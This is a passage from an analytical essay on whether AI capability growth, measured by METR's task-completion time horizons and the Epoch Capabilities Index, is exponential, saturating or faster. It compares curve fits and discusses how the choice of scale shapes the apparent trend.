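METR has since changed its tasks, which complicates testing exponential growth against a saturating curve. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first set of tasks covers models up to November 2025, and a larger set has replaced it. On the larger set, METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. It gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos, added in May 2026, is the last model on METR's chart.

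The logistic curve can be tested on the larger set alone. After its midpoint, a logistic curve is above half its ceiling, so it cannot double again. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint, but the horizon rose 3.4-fold in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 4.5-fold from GPT-5 to Mythos. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Even if the Opus 4.6 figure were cut by 20% and the GPT-5 figure were left unchanged, the rise would still be 2.7-fold.

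The ceiling supports the same conclusion. The paper's text doesn't give it, but the squared errors limit how high it can be. They average 27.4 over 15 models, for a total of 411, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than the square root of 411, or about 20 minutes. If GPT-5's horizon is taken as 214 minutes, the curve was at 234 minutes at most when that model came out. The curve had reached half its ceiling two months earlier, so the ceiling is less than eight hours. It is probably well below that, because a ceiling of eight hours would put the curve at about four hours on 6 June 2025, only seven weeks after o3 came out with a horizon of 110 minutes.

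The two-part model also did badly, even before the plateau it predicts. Ge and colleagues say its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. An exponential starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days reaches about five hours in February 2026 and eight hours in early July. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February.

Growth since 2024 has also clearly been faster than METR's own long-run exponential, which doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole record since 2019. The change of tasks may account for some of the gap between the old trend and the new estimates.

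These tests are less certain than they look, because few of the longest tasks have reliable human times. A statistician who works with METR put the number at about 5 of the 30 longest, with estimates for the rest. The statistician had also heard that, for tasks with both, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 were really six hours and GPT-5's were correct, the rise would be only 1.7-fold, which could fit a logistic curve past its midpoint. But for Mythos to fit too, its error would have to be even larger and in the same direction, so it is more likely that the slowdown had not happened.

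#### How long trends last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks cases where forecasters predicted an S-curve too early. He puts the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues first, citing the next model released after their analysis. Repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off come second, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise come third. Alexander selected all three failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives a case where growth did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since.

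For people who don't know what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In his version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. He dates rapid AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years.

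The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander's own rule counts from the last time the trend changed. If the last change was the acceleration of 2024, the trend is only about two years old, and its chance of lasting another two falls to 50%. He prefers to forecast from an understanding of data centres, algorithms and spending. This is sensible, because the rule gives little guidance when people can reasonably disagree about when a trend began.

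### Several shapes fit the record

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results, using the same statistical method for each. He gives each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty, which rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. If ability rises in a straight line over time, the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve gives faster than exponential growth, a power law can give faster or slower growth, and the fourth curve saturates.

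All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The scores for the four curves come from leave-one-out cross-validation. The left-out results are scattered across the whole record, so the method tests whether a curve can fill gaps in past results. It provides little evidence about whether the curve can be extended beyond the last model.

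Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The method starts with a guess about the date and updates it using the data. Here the guess barely changed, so METR's record can't be used to date a singularity or rule one out. Someone who works on METR's analysis replied that the main fits left out models from before 2024, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the full record best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and found that the curves' scores were, if anything, closer together.

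The power-law fit adds some information because it could have shown growth either slower or faster than exponential. It showed faster-than-exponential growth, so the data gave no support for a slowdown by early 2026, but this doesn't rule out a ceiling.

Moss and METR's analysts also disagreed about horizons at an 80% success rate, which depend on how much the difficulty of equally long tasks varies. Moss calculated that METR's figures are about ten times too high. The METR statistician's own model gave figures about twice as high as METR's. Changes like these would move the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart but hardly affect its slope. Moss found that cutting the horizons tenfold would delay the forecasts by about a year at most.

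### The shape depends on the scale

An exponential in minutes is a straight line in the logarithm of minutes, and either could serve as a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is closer to the logarithm. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each test together. In the simplest version,

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

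so each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor.

The best ECI score has risen from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Within each period, it rose roughly in a straight line.

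AI progress on this index is linear, with a steeper slope since 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, with a shorter doubling time since 2024. Both descriptions can be true of the same systems, because whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Linear growth on one scale is therefore not necessarily slower than exponential growth on another.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated ability scores from METR's results for 26 AIs and 228 tasks. After rescaling, the leading models' scores almost matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore nearly the same as a chart of ability rising in a straight line, with the vertical axis marked in hours.

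An AI's estimated time horizon depends on how a task's difficulty for the AI relates to the time a person needs to do it. METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the data. On that curve, difficulty barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range it rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

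They checked this by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting the models to four groups at a time and predicting results on the fifth. Their estimates did better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. They do not challenge the exponential trend, which they call "entirely empirical".

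Their result affects how to read a future bend in the trend. METR's tasks go up to 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If each doubling of human time above 16 hours added twice as much difficulty as before, an AI whose ability kept rising steadily would take twice as long to double its horizon. The line on METR's logarithmic chart would bend downward even though AI progress hadn't slowed. If difficulty were flat over some range of longer tasks, the horizon would rise sharply instead. A logistic curve fitted to the first case, or a hyperbola fitted to the second, would reflect how difficulty changes with task length more than how the AI improves.

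#### What exponential capability means

METR measures AI capabilities by the length of the software tasks that the best systems complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the tasks take humans. Growth has been exponential in the sense that this length has doubled at fairly regular intervals, and faster since 2024. A doubling doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become twice as intelligent or useful.

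The time horizon also depends on whose time METR counts. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix real problems in METR's own software. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so a one-hour horizon is closer to an hour of work by a skilled newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

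METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and, in most cases, automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would suggest, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between the two when it tested AI systems on understanding videos.

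The feedback exponent also depends on the scale used to measure AI capability. If A in dA/dt = cA^p is the time horizon, exponential growth means p = 1, but if A is the logarithm of the horizon, the same growth is linear and p = 0. An intelligence explosion depends on AI's effect on research, which neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures directly.

Rescaling can't hide a real plateau, though, because if the best systems stopped improving, their horizons, ECI scores and percentage scores would all flatten. Percentages also flatten near 100 while systems continue to improve, so a plateau is convincing only on measures that still have room to rise. The ECI had not flattened by September 2026. It rose by about 16 points a year over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than its average since 2024.

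Growth to infinity could also arise from the scale. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete every task that human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, METR's curve will have to rise faster than exponentially and reach infinity on the date of its release, which would be a mathematical singularity even though the system's abilities were finite.
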